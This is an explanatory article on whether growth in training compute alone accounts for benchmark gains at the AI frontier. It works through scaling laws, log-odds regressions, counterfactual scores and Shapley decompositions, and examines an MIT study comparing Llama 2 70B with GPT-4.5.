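# Whether compute scaling alone accounts for performance gains at the AI frontier

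## What does it mean for compute alone to account for a gain?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and, as a result, can answer exam questions, write software and solve mathematics problems. Scores on standard tests of these abilities have climbed steeply since 2022. Over the same period, developers used far more computation and more text for training, and changed how they build and train their models. Researchers want to know how much each change contributed to the rise in scores. One answer is that the growth in computation would have been enough by itself, at least for frontier models, which are those with the best or nearly the best scores when released.

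The effects of these changes are hard to separate because the changes arrived together. For example, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that between Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, the largest model grew from 65 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the training text grew from 1.4 to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team also cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed the mix of sources, doubled the length of text the model can take in at once and altered part of its internal design. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%, but those two scores don't show how many of the 5.5 points came from size and how many from cleaner data. The same problem affects the whole field. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, list it among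 the limits of their own estimates, since developers have tended to introduce better methods and bigger models at the same time.

### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Researchers usually estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. For the largest Llama 2 model, this gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The same calculation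 gives about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest Llama 1 model, so compute rose by roughly half from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

The number of tokens is a factor in the formula, so training on more data counts as more compute, but improving the quality of the data does not. If a developer replaces raw web pages with well-chosen text of the same length, the compute estimate stays the same, and any improvement in scores will look like an improvement in method.

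According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is a total increase of roughly 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which are the easiest unit for counting growth this large.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that predicts a model's error or score from its compute, parameters or data. Kaplan and colleagues studied the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided that the developer picks a suitable model size and has enough data. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, which is why many people in the field came to treat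 compute as the main way to improve models.

A scaling law belongs to a recipe, though, and a better recipe has a different law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data. For any fixed budget there is a best split between N and D, and the fit implied that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. To check, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.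 Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Compute cannot explain that gap, as it was the same for both.

### Benchmark scores and log-odds

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Much of the argument about frontier progress depends on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) counts over 12,000 questions in 14 fields. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, raised the number of answer options from four to ten, so blind guessing earns about 10%. Analysts often rescale the scores so that guessing earns zero and a perfect score remains 100%.

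Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so they can't keep rising in a straight line as compute grows. They tend to follow an S-curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which studies models that learn by trial and reward, describes slow growth at low compute, then a steep rise, then saturation. On such a curve, the increase in compute needed to gain ten percentage points depends on the starting score. A researcher who divides percentage points among inputs will therefore credit whichever input happened to grow during the steep part.

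The usual remedy is to convert scores into log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). A score of 50% becomes 0, and an increase of 1 in log-odds raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. If the S-curve has the standard logistic form, its log-odds form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The slope of that line, called the compute coefficient, is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. The conversion also fits the older scaling laws, as an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows. Near the ceiling, the share of wrong answers is approximately e^(−x), where x is the log-odds. If x rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the share of wrong answers falls as a power of compute.

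Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 open models from 21 families, a family being a set of models in several sizes built to the same recipe. They combined several benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Within each family whose compute they knew, that measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Families typically have only three to five sizes, though, so a good fit is fairly easy to get. More important here, families differed a great deal in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so no single line fits all the recipes.

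### Effective compute

Better methods and more compute both raise scores, so it helps to measure them in the same unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, explains the standard way to do this. On a plot of capability against compute, a better method shifts the line to the left, because a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. If the new method needs only a third of the compute, it has a compute factor of 3, and a developer who adopts it has in effect tripled their compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by that factor.

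Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training methods improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives about a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Actual compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude in that increase.

The weak point is the estimate of the factor for methods, because researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually fit a scaling law and call whatever compute fails to explain "progress". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after economists have counted labor and capital. The remainder includes better training algorithms, but also cleaner data, practice on questions that resemble the test, and errors in the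 compute estimates. Treating better methods as a leftward shift also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and there is good reason to doubt that.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Compute accounts for the gain" can mean at least four things:

1. Compute explains most of the differences between models.
2. Compute explains most of a frontier model's level of performance.
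3. The growth in compute would have been sufficient for the rise in frontier scores.
4. Nothing else contributed to the rise.

How much of the difference between models compute explains depends on which models are in the sample. If they were all trained with the same amount of compute, it explains none of the differences in their scores, however strongly scores respond to compute. Compute can therefore explain a small share of the differences between models and still be sufficient to account for a gain. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attributed 32% of the variation across 809 models to compute, yet concluded that scaling alone can account for the whole rise at the frontier.

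A claim about how much compute contributes to a model's performance level needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the answer. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds, and a frontier model trained with 10^25 FLOP also has better methods that add 0.5. Compute supplies 4 units of its 4.5-unit lead over an old-method model trained with 10^21 FLOP, or 89%, but only 1 unit of its 1.5-unit lead over an old-method model trained with 10^24 FLOP, or 67%. Even careful people switch between levels and differences. The abstract by Mertens and colleagues attributes 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier to compute, while MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the research group behind the study, gives the same percentages for "performance".

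Compute alone is sufficient for a gain if a model trained with the old techniques and the new compute budget would have achieved the same gain. This is a counterfactual, because nobody trained that model. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Records of past models do not show how it would have performed if someone had scaled it up tenfold with the techniques of its day. An experiment could show this, but it would be very expensive. Without one, researchers have to infer the answer from models that also differ in other ways.

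Compute growth can also be sufficient to explain a gain when other things contributed to it. Suppose an old frontier model scores 27% and a new one scores 73%, which in log-odds is a rise of 2, from −1 to +1. The new model used a hundred times the compute, and each factor of ten adds 1, so compute growth was sufficient because the old recipe on the new budget would have reached 73% as well. Suppose also that the field had found better methods, which raised the new model's score by 0.5 in log-odds, but that slightly poor training choices lowered its score by 0.5 in log-odds. The total rise is still 2, but without the better methods the new model would have scored only 62%, so compute was not the only contributor.

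When contributions add up, compute can account for the full rise alongside another positive contribution only if a third contribution is negative. In the example, the clumsiness is the negative one. A finding that compute is sufficient therefore depends as much on the offsetting item as on compute, and if the offset is really an error in the estimate of the compute, the finding is in doubt.

### Why forecasters care

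Forecasters often project growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth in hardware quality, spending and algorithmic efficiency into a single rate of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. A single rate is convenient as long as all three keep growing, but if compute growth slows, forecasters need to know how much each factor contributed to past gains.

Whether compute alone accounts for a gain also matters for regulation. Some proposals would have governments monitor training runs above a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that better methods lower the compute needed for a dangerous model, so the threshold must keep falling, and at some point the training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors. The paper cites estimates of the yearly fall in required compute that range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

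The expectation that scale drives progress has a solid basis. Loss has followed compute over many orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues found that details of a model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within a wide range. Epoch AI writes on its dashboard, "The story is dominated by scale." The Epoch AI essay also includes a plausibility argument against its own numbers. Its best guess is that methods (including data) improve about tenfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' algorithms do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

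The case for methods is strong too. Chinchilla beat Gopher with equal compute. According to the same essay, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, does far better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with about the same training compute, and capabilities kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. The essay's 80% confidence range for the yearly gain is 2-fold to 50-fold.

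If compute grows fivefold a year, its share of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude, depends on how fast methods improve. Compute supplies about 59% of that growth if methods improve 3-fold a year, 41% at 10-fold, and 28% at 60-fold. The highest figures may not apply to the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking how little compute a developer needs to match an existing capability. A developer who is catching up can learn from more advanced models and sometimes train on their output. The developer of the best model doesn't have that help, so the frontier could still advance mostly through compute even if others catch up quickly.

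## How does a regression become a counterfactual benchmark score?

Researchers start with a table of real models that lists each one's score, training compute, release date and developer. They fit an equation to the table, then calculate the counterfactual score by changing the compute value and keeping everything else the same. The same fitted equation can produce several different percentages for "the share due to compute".

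### The regression equation

The equation that Mertens and colleagues fit is a good general form:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score, and β is the compute coefficient. Ordinary least squares finds the constant, β and the effects that minimize the sum of squared residuals over all the models.

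A period effect is a single number shared by all models released in the same period. The baseline period has an effect of zero. If the latest period has an effect of 0.5, a typical model from that period has log-odds 0.5 higher than a baseline-period model with the same compute and developer. Researchers interpret this number as shared algorithmic progress. Developer effects work the same way, with one group of developers as the baseline.

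The residual, or model effect, is the gap between a model's actual log-odds and the sum of the other terms. This definition makes the equation hold exactly for every model in the table, so the differences between two models' terms always sum to the difference in their log-odds. But the residual combines very different things, including the effects of clever fine-tuning, luck, and any error in the compute estimate.

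Some researchers replace the period effects with a linear time trend. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this, using an estimated capability rating instead of log-odds. A model's rating then depends only on the logarithm of its compute and the years since the earliest model in the data. This version has fewer parameters to estimate, but it forces progress to be equally fast every year.

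### Subtracting the first model from the last

To explain a gain, researchers write the equation once for the first model and once for the last, and subtract. The constant is the same in both, so it cancels:

change in log-odds = β × log10(new compute / old compute) + change in period effect + change in developer effect + change in residual

Each term on the right is one factor's contribution. The "scaling alone" counterfactual keeps the compute term and sets the other three to zero. It describes a model built by the first model's developer in the first model's period, but with the last model's compute. To get its score, researchers add the compute term to the first model's log-odds and convert the result, x, back with score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

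Here is an invented example. An old frontier model scores 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The new frontier model used 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude, and β is 0.8, so compute contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The other terms contribute 0.6 between them, perhaps +0.5 for the period, +0.3 for a better developer and −0.2 for the residual. Call all of that "methods" for short. The equation then gives four scores:

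| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 30.0% | 43.8% |
| 100 times the compute | 68.0% | 79.5% |

Developers trained only the models at the top left and the bottom right, so the other two scores are counterfactuals. Scaling alone takes the old model to about 68%, methods alone to about 44%, and both together to about 79%. In this example, scaling alone isn't enough to produce the whole gain, though it comes fairly close.

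If the researcher has rescaled the scores so that guessing earns zero, the result must also be converted back to the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a test where guessing earns 10%, a rescaled 68% corresponds to 10 + 0.9 × 68, or about 71% of questions answered correctly. Models that do no better than guessing can't be included in the regression, because log-odds are undefined for a rescaled score of zero or below.

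"Leaving everything else as it was" includes keeping the old model's residual, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the old model scored well for its compute because its team tuned it unusually carefully. The counterfactual then assumes that a model trained with 100 times the compute would be tuned just as well relative to its peers. Bigger training runs leave less room for trial and error, so the counterfactual score may be too high.

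The counterfactual score is also only as precise as the estimate of β. If the data are consistent with any coefficient from 0.6 to 1.0, the score from scaling alone could be anywhere from 59% to 76%. The uncertainty grows with the compute gap between the two models, because the equation multiplies any error in β by the number of orders of magnitude in that gap.

### Compute factors

A contribution of 0.6 in log-odds doesn't mean much to most readers. The compute factor translates it into the extra compute that would have had the same effect. Let M be that multiple, and let δ be the effect. Multiplying compute by M must add exactly δ:

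β × log10(M × compute) = β × log10(compute) + δ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the left side equals β × log10(compute) + β × log10(M). Cancelling the common term leaves β × log10(M) = δ, and therefore

M = 10^(δ / β)

In the example, M = 10^(0.6 / 0.8) = 10^0.75, or about 5.6, so the new methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 5.6. Effective compute therefore rose 100 × 5.6 = 560-fold, and putting 560 into the compute term reproduces the full 2.2 rise in log-odds. The same formula converts developer effects and residuals. Mertens and colleagues use it to convert a period effect of 0.69 and a coefficient of 0.79 into a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

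Compute factors are very sensitive to β because it is in the denominator of an exponent. If β were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the same methods would be worth 10 times the compute. The appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which derives its compute factor from the same kind of equation, shows the same problem with real data. Its estimate of the yearly gain in capability at fixed compute is reasonably tight, at 0.37 with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.46. But the resulting compute factor is about 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40, which is nearly a sixfold range.

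β also pulls the two sides of the comparison in opposite directions. A lower β makes the contribution of scaling smaller and the compute factor for methods larger. Any mistake in that one number therefore counts twice when someone sets "compute grew this much" beside "methods were worth that much".

### Why log-odds add and percentage points do not

In log-odds, the shares in the example are 1.6 / 2.2 = 73% for scaling and 0.6 / 2.2 = 27% for methods. The order in which the factors change doesn't affect these shares, because the equation is a sum and each term adds the same amount whatever the other terms are.

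Unlike its contribution in log-odds, a factor's contribution in percentage points depends on the order in which the factors are changed, because the curve from log-odds to scores bends. Near a score p, a small step in log-odds moves the score by about p × (1 − p) times the step. That multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Changing the first factor moves the model to another part of the curve, where the next factor's contribution in log-odds changes the score by a different number of points.

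If scaling comes first, it raises the score from 30.0% to 68.0%, a gain of 38.0 points, and methods add the last 11.5. If methods come first, they add 13.8 points, and scaling then raises the score from 43.8% to 79.5%, a gain of 35.6 (differences are calculated from unrounded scores). Both figures for scaling are meaningful, because the old model would have gained 38.0 points from the new budget and the new model would have lost 35.6 points on the old one.

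The gap is small in this case because both models are near the middle of the curve, but it can be much larger. Suppose the old model scored 5% and everything else stayed the same. Methods would then be worth 3.8 points if they changed first and 11.5 points, about three times as much, if they changed second, after scaling had lifted the model onto the steep part of the curve. Mertens and colleagues report their split in log-odds for this reason, arguing that a split in points would treat a curved relationship as linear and bias the shares.

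However, the terms add in log-odds because the researcher chose an equation in which β stays the same whatever the methods. If new methods raised β from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, the hundredfold increase in compute would add 1.6 to the log-odds with the old methods and 1.8 with the new ones, so the order would matter in log-odds too.

### Shapley values

When the order in which factors change affects how much credit each one gets, the usual way to avoid choosing an order is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, adapted it for economists who study inequality by treating each factor as a player.

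The two factors can be changed in two orders, so each factor's credit is its average gain across both. Scaling gets 36.8 points, the average of 38.0 and 35.6, and methods get 12.7, the average of 13.8 and 11.5. Together they add up to the full gain of 49.5 points. Scaling's share is 74%, close to its 73% share in log-odds.

For n factors the general formula is

credit for factor j = sum over all sets s without j of [k! × (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [f(s and j) − f(s)]

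Here s is a set of factors that have already changed, k is the number of factors in it, and f is the predicted outcome once those factors have changed. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in s come before j. Three factors can change in six orders, so a factor's contribution gets a weight of 1/3 when it changes first, 1/3 when it changes last, and 1/6 in each of the two cases where it changes second. Calculating the contributions of n factors requires 2^n predicted outcomes, or 16 for an equation with compute, period, developer and residual.

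*A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reasons for using this average. The credits sum to the total, the order of the factors doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and the credits rescale with the outcome. No other rule has all four properties. In an example where the outcome contains the product of two factors, the Shapley rule splits the product's value equally between them.

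An equal split is a fair convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't predict what any model would score. Whether scaling alone would have been enough depends on the effect of changing compute first, which is 38.0 points in the example, not the Shapley share of 36.8. The two measures can differ by much more. For the model that started at 5%, scaling alone would have added 15.7 points, but compute's Shapley share is 19.6 because it averages in the case where methods improved first.

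Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2012) proposes splitting a change into each factor's separate effect plus interaction effects. In the first example, scaling alone adds 38.0 points and methods alone add 13.8, which together exceed the actual gain, so the interaction is about −2.4 points. This approach keeps the answer to the counterfactual question visible, but it doesn't produce the single percentage that most readers want, which is probably why Shapley shares are more common in this literature.

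### Models with separate terms for parameters and data

The regression above has a single term for compute, while other studies include a separate term for data. In those studies, the order matters even in log-odds, and researchers cannot read the shares off the coefficients.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* predicts the accuracy of image classifiers as the product of two S-curves:

accuracy = S(compute, year) × S(data, year)

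The regression models accuracy as the product of two curves. One rises with training compute, the other with the number of training images, and both shift upward each year as methods improve. Each curve caps the result, so if the data curve is at 0.6, accuracy cannot exceed 60% however much compute is used.

An invented example shows the effect on the shares. The compute curve rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the data curve from 0.6 to 0.8, so accuracy rises from 30% to 72%, or by 1.79 in log-odds. If compute changes first, accuracy reaches 54% and compute contributes 1.01. If data changes first, accuracy reaches 40%, and compute then contributes 1.35 because the ceiling is higher. The Shapley average of the two contributions is 1.18, or 66% of the rise.

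*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* averages over the six possible orders of year, compute and data in this way. It calculates the shares twice, once in percentage points and once in log-odds. The choice of scale makes little difference to the comparison between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the later BiT-L, where compute gets 47.2% of the credit in percentage points and 46.6% in log-odds.

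Ho and colleagues face a similar problem with language models. They start from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let better methods shrink both of its penalties, for a finite model and for finite data, a little every year:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × years)

N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The β here is an exponent on data, not the compute coefficient. Ho and colleagues leave out the loss of a perfect predictor, which their data could not determine. Within each penalty, the effects of scale and methods multiply. If a larger N has already cut the first penalty to a tenth, the same improvement in methods lowers it by only a tenth as much, so the contribution of methods depends on which change is counted first. Ho and colleagues therefore also use Shapley values, with four factors: parameters,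 data, and the efficiency with which models use each.

### Shares of variance, level and change

A fitted equation can yield three quite different kinds of "share due to compute".

A share of variance concerns the differences among all the models in the table. R² is the fraction of the variation in log-odds that the equation reproduces, and researchers divide it among compute, periods and developers. The order in which factors are added matters here too, even though the equation is a plain sum, because the factors overlap. Suppose compute alone gives an R² of 0.50, release dates alone give 0.30, and both together give 0.55. Compute explains much of what the dates explain, since newer models tend to be bigger. Compute adds 0.50 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second, so its Shapley share is the average, 0.375. Release dates get 0.175, and the remaining 0.45 is the residual. Mertens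 and colleagues obtained their 32% for compute with this kind of calculation.

A share of a level is the fraction of one model's performance attributed to compute. It depends on the baseline, and the equation has no natural one. Suppose the new model in the first example used 10^25 FLOP. Its compute term is 0.8 × 25 = 20, its methods term is 0.6, and its log-odds are 1.35, so the constant must be −19.25. That constant is the predicted log-odds of a model trained with a single arithmetic operation, which would score less than a millionth of a percent. The constant has no practical meaning, but it is nearly as large in magnitude as the compute term, so the share attributed to compute is determined by how the researcher treats it.

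If the researcher drops the constant and compares the other terms, compute contributes 20 of the total 20.6, or 97%. If the researcher instead measures compute in petaFLOP-days, another common unit equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, the compute term shrinks to about 4 and its share falls to 87%, although the model and its predictions are the same. Because the percentage depends on the choice of unit, it isn't a fact about the model.

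The treatment of the regression's constant affects published numbers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of their first frontier model's performance to scaling, and 88% of their last one's, without explaining how the constant enters the calculation. Their coefficients reproduce both percentages if compute is counted from about 10^18 FLOP. Dropping the constant would give 93% and 95%, so scaling's share would rise by about two points between the two models instead of eleven.

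A share of the change between two models avoids the difficulty, because the constant cancels in the subtraction and the first model serves as the baseline. The units of compute cancel too, since only the ratio of new to old compute matters. This share is the relevant one for judging whether scaling was sufficient. It can exceed 100% when another contribution is negative, and Audoly and colleagues warn that shares become misleading in that case. Reporting the contributions themselves, in log-odds, is then safer than converting them to percentages.

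### When the calculation describes a cause

The formula's score for "only compute changed" is right only if β measures the effect of extra compute on a model. A regression alone can't establish that. It compares models from the same period and the same developer, or group of developers, that differ in compute, so β also includes the effects of everything else that tends to differ between them.

Suppose the true effect of a tenfold increase in compute is 0.5, but teams with ten times the budget also tend to have better data, which adds another 0.3. If the table has no column for data quality, the regression returns a β of 0.8. In the first example, scaling alone would then take the old model from 30% to 54%, rather than the estimated 68%. Compute's share of the change in log-odds would fall from 73% to 45%. The compute factor for everything else would rise from 5.6 to about 250, because the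 remaining effect doubles and is divided by a smaller coefficient.

If big budgets and good data keep arriving together, the inflated β still predicts the next large model's score quite well. But it fails as an estimate of what compute achieves without the good data, which is what the counterfactual requires. β can also be too low, since random errors in the compute estimates tend to flatten the slope and understate the effect of compute.

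The appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists as the main problem with its simple regression that better methods are correlated with larger budgets, though the estimate was close to those from two other approaches. Biewen similarly cautions that any decomposition describes causes only if the researcher has specified the counterfactual outcomes correctly.

The equation can also produce scores for models that no developer could build. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* notes that its formula will predict the accuracy of a model with an enormous set of images and almost no compute, even though processing each image takes some compute. The "scaling alone" model is more plausible, but its developer would still need more parameters or more text to use 100 times the compute, and the old recipe would have to keep working at that size.

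## Which study found that scaling covers the whole frontier gain?

The finding comes from Mertens and colleagues at MIT, who asked whether leading AI companies have a "secret sauce", meaning private techniques that get better scores than rivals' methods from the same compute. They concluded that such techniques exist but matter mainly for small, cheap models. In their view, the best models improved because developers trained them with far more compute, so a company or country without growing access to compute will probably fall behind.

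Mertens and colleagues posted the paper on 6 February 2026. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists it only as a working paper, and there seems to be no published reply. Some press coverage applied the result too broadly. Robotics and Automation News (2026), for instance, reported that massive computing power is the main driver of the rapid improvement in language models generally, whereas Mertens and colleagues draw that conclusion only for the frontier.

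### The sample of 809 models

Each of the 809 models has a release date between October 2022 and March 2025, an MMLU-Pro score rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, and an estimate of training compute. Most scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, published comparable test results for more than 4,000 open models. The leaderboard omits closed models, such as OpenAI's, and several of the largest open ones, and it does not list the number of training tokens.

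Mertens and colleagues filled these gaps from other sources. They took scores for 87 more models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, although developers had reported some of those scores themselves. They collected token counts by hand from model pages and papers. For leading closed models, whose developers keep the sizes secret, they used LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, a public list that includes estimates of parameters and training tokens. According to the appendix, they made 49 additions from this list. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model at the end of the frontier comparison, is one such estimate.

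Most of the 809 models did not come from separate large training runs. On the leaderboard, 770 models trace back to 211 base models, which are the product of initial text-prediction training and can then be fine-tuned by other people. Mertens and colleagues gave each fine-tuned version the token count of its base, so all versions of one base model have the same compute, and compute cannot explain any difference in their scores in the regression. The models are also dated by upload, so a version fine-tuned in 2024 from a 2023 base counts as a 2024 model, even though most of its training used 2023 methods. That could make shared progress look smaller than it was.

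The sample has no reasoning models because the data did not include the compute they use when answering. Mertens and colleagues sorted the remaining models into three release periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten large developers each have their own developer effect. The others fall into three groups by their models' average compute, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline.

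### The estimated effects

The compute coefficient is 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute would take a model from 50% to about 69% if its period, developer and model effects stayed the same. The whole counterfactual depends on this coefficient, which has a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17 (standard error 0.192).

Shared progress between the first and last periods is 0.692 in log-odds, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Oddly, the estimate for the middle period is slightly higher, at 0.702, so the regression places all of the shared progress before mid-2024. The standard errors (0.18 and 0.13) are large enough to allow for some later progress, and many later uploads were built on old base models, which may have hidden part of it.

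The developer effects vary widely. The table lists each one with its standard error and the compute factor it implies, relative to small developers.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
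| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study provides little evidence about whether these companies have a secret sauce, even though they are among the most likely to have one at the frontier. The large, precise estimates are for Nvidia and Microsoft. Mertens and colleagues see weak signs that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, perhaps because experiments are easier to repeat at small scale, but the relationship is not statistically significant.

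Models from the same developer also differ widely. After the regression removes developer and period effects, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times more compute. That gap is about 1.3 in log-odds. Fine-tuning, specialization in some subjects, luck in training and errors in the compute figures could all contribute to it.

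With all these effects included, the equation explains a little over half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.526). Compute's Shapley share of the variation is 32%, and the model effects, which are the unexplained part, make up 47%. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 122 models from the ten large developers, compute's share rose to 45% and the unexplained part fell to 36%. When they split those 122 models at the median compute, the unexplained part was 39% among the larger models and 32% among the smaller ones. Across the four samples, developer effects explain between 14% and 34% of the variation, and shared progress explains between 3% and 10%.

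Methods could have improved substantially despite the low share for shared progress. All 809 models come from a span of two and a half years and fall into only three periods, so release dates can't explain much of the difference between one model and another. Compute varies widely, and a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues measured the frontier gain by comparing the best-scoring model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last period, GPT-4.5. The rescaled score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, equivalent to answering about 37% and 86% of the questions correctly. The log-odds of the rescaled score rose by 2.5, from −0.84 to 1.70. Estimated compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP.

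The first column of numbers below is the published split. The other two, calculated from the unrounded coefficients, show each contribution as a multiple of compute and as the score Llama 2 70B would have reached if only that factor had changed.

| Factor | Contribution in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute | Score if only this changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 | 5,000 times more | 89% |
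| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times more | 46% |
| Developer | +0.3 | 2.2 times more | 36% |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 50 times less | 10% |
| All four | +2.5 | 1,700 times more | 84.6% |

Scaling alone would raise Llama 2 70B's score to about 89%, above GPT-4.5's actual score. Without extra compute, shared progress and the change of developer together would raise it only to about 53% (54% using the rounded contributions). These estimates are the basis for the claim that scaling can account for the entire gain at the frontier.

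Scaling contributes more than the total because another contribution is negative. The rise in score was equivalent to using about 1,700 times more compute, but developers used 5,000 times more. With only scaling, shared progress and the developer effect, the equation would predict a score of about 95% for GPT-4.5. It scored 84.6%, and the model effect of −1.3 accounts for the difference. Mertens and colleagues interpret that effect to mean that GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

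The published coefficients can be used to separate the two models' contributions to the −1.3. The equation predicts a score of about 15% for a typical Meta model with Llama 2 70B's compute and release period. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, so its own model effect was about +0.87. The equation predicts about 90% for a typical OpenAI model with GPT-4.5's compute and release period. GPT-4.5 scored below that, with a model effect of about −0.47. Roughly two-thirds of the −1.3 therefore comes from Llama 2 70B's strong performance for its compute, and the rest from GPT-4.5's shortfall.

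The counterfactual assumes that Llama 2 70B keeps its advantage while its compute grows 5,000-fold. The same increase would take a typical Meta model of that size from 15% to about 77%, which is below GPT-4.5's score. Scaling accounts for about 75% of the rise in log-odds between the two predicted scores, 15% and 90%. So by the study's coefficients, scaling is sufficient only if whatever made Llama 2 70B unusually good would have persisted as compute grew.

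Llama 2 70B is in the comparison because it had the highest score of its period, and the top scorer tends to be a model that did well for its compute, partly by luck. A second training run with the same methods and a bigger budget might therefore not keep that advantage. But if the advantage came from something repeatable, such as careful preparation of the training data, it is fair to assume that the second run would keep it.

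The compute coefficient is also imprecise. Over 3.7 orders of magnitude, its 95% interval implies a contribution from scaling of between 1.5 and 4.3, and a score from scaling alone of between 67% and 97%. At the low end, other factors would have to explain a substantial part of the gain. The developer contribution of +0.3 is even less certain, because it is the difference between OpenAI's effect and Meta's, and OpenAI's has a standard error of 0.69. The result also depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's size, and scaling contributes much less in a version of the table that ends with DeepSeek-V3 instead.

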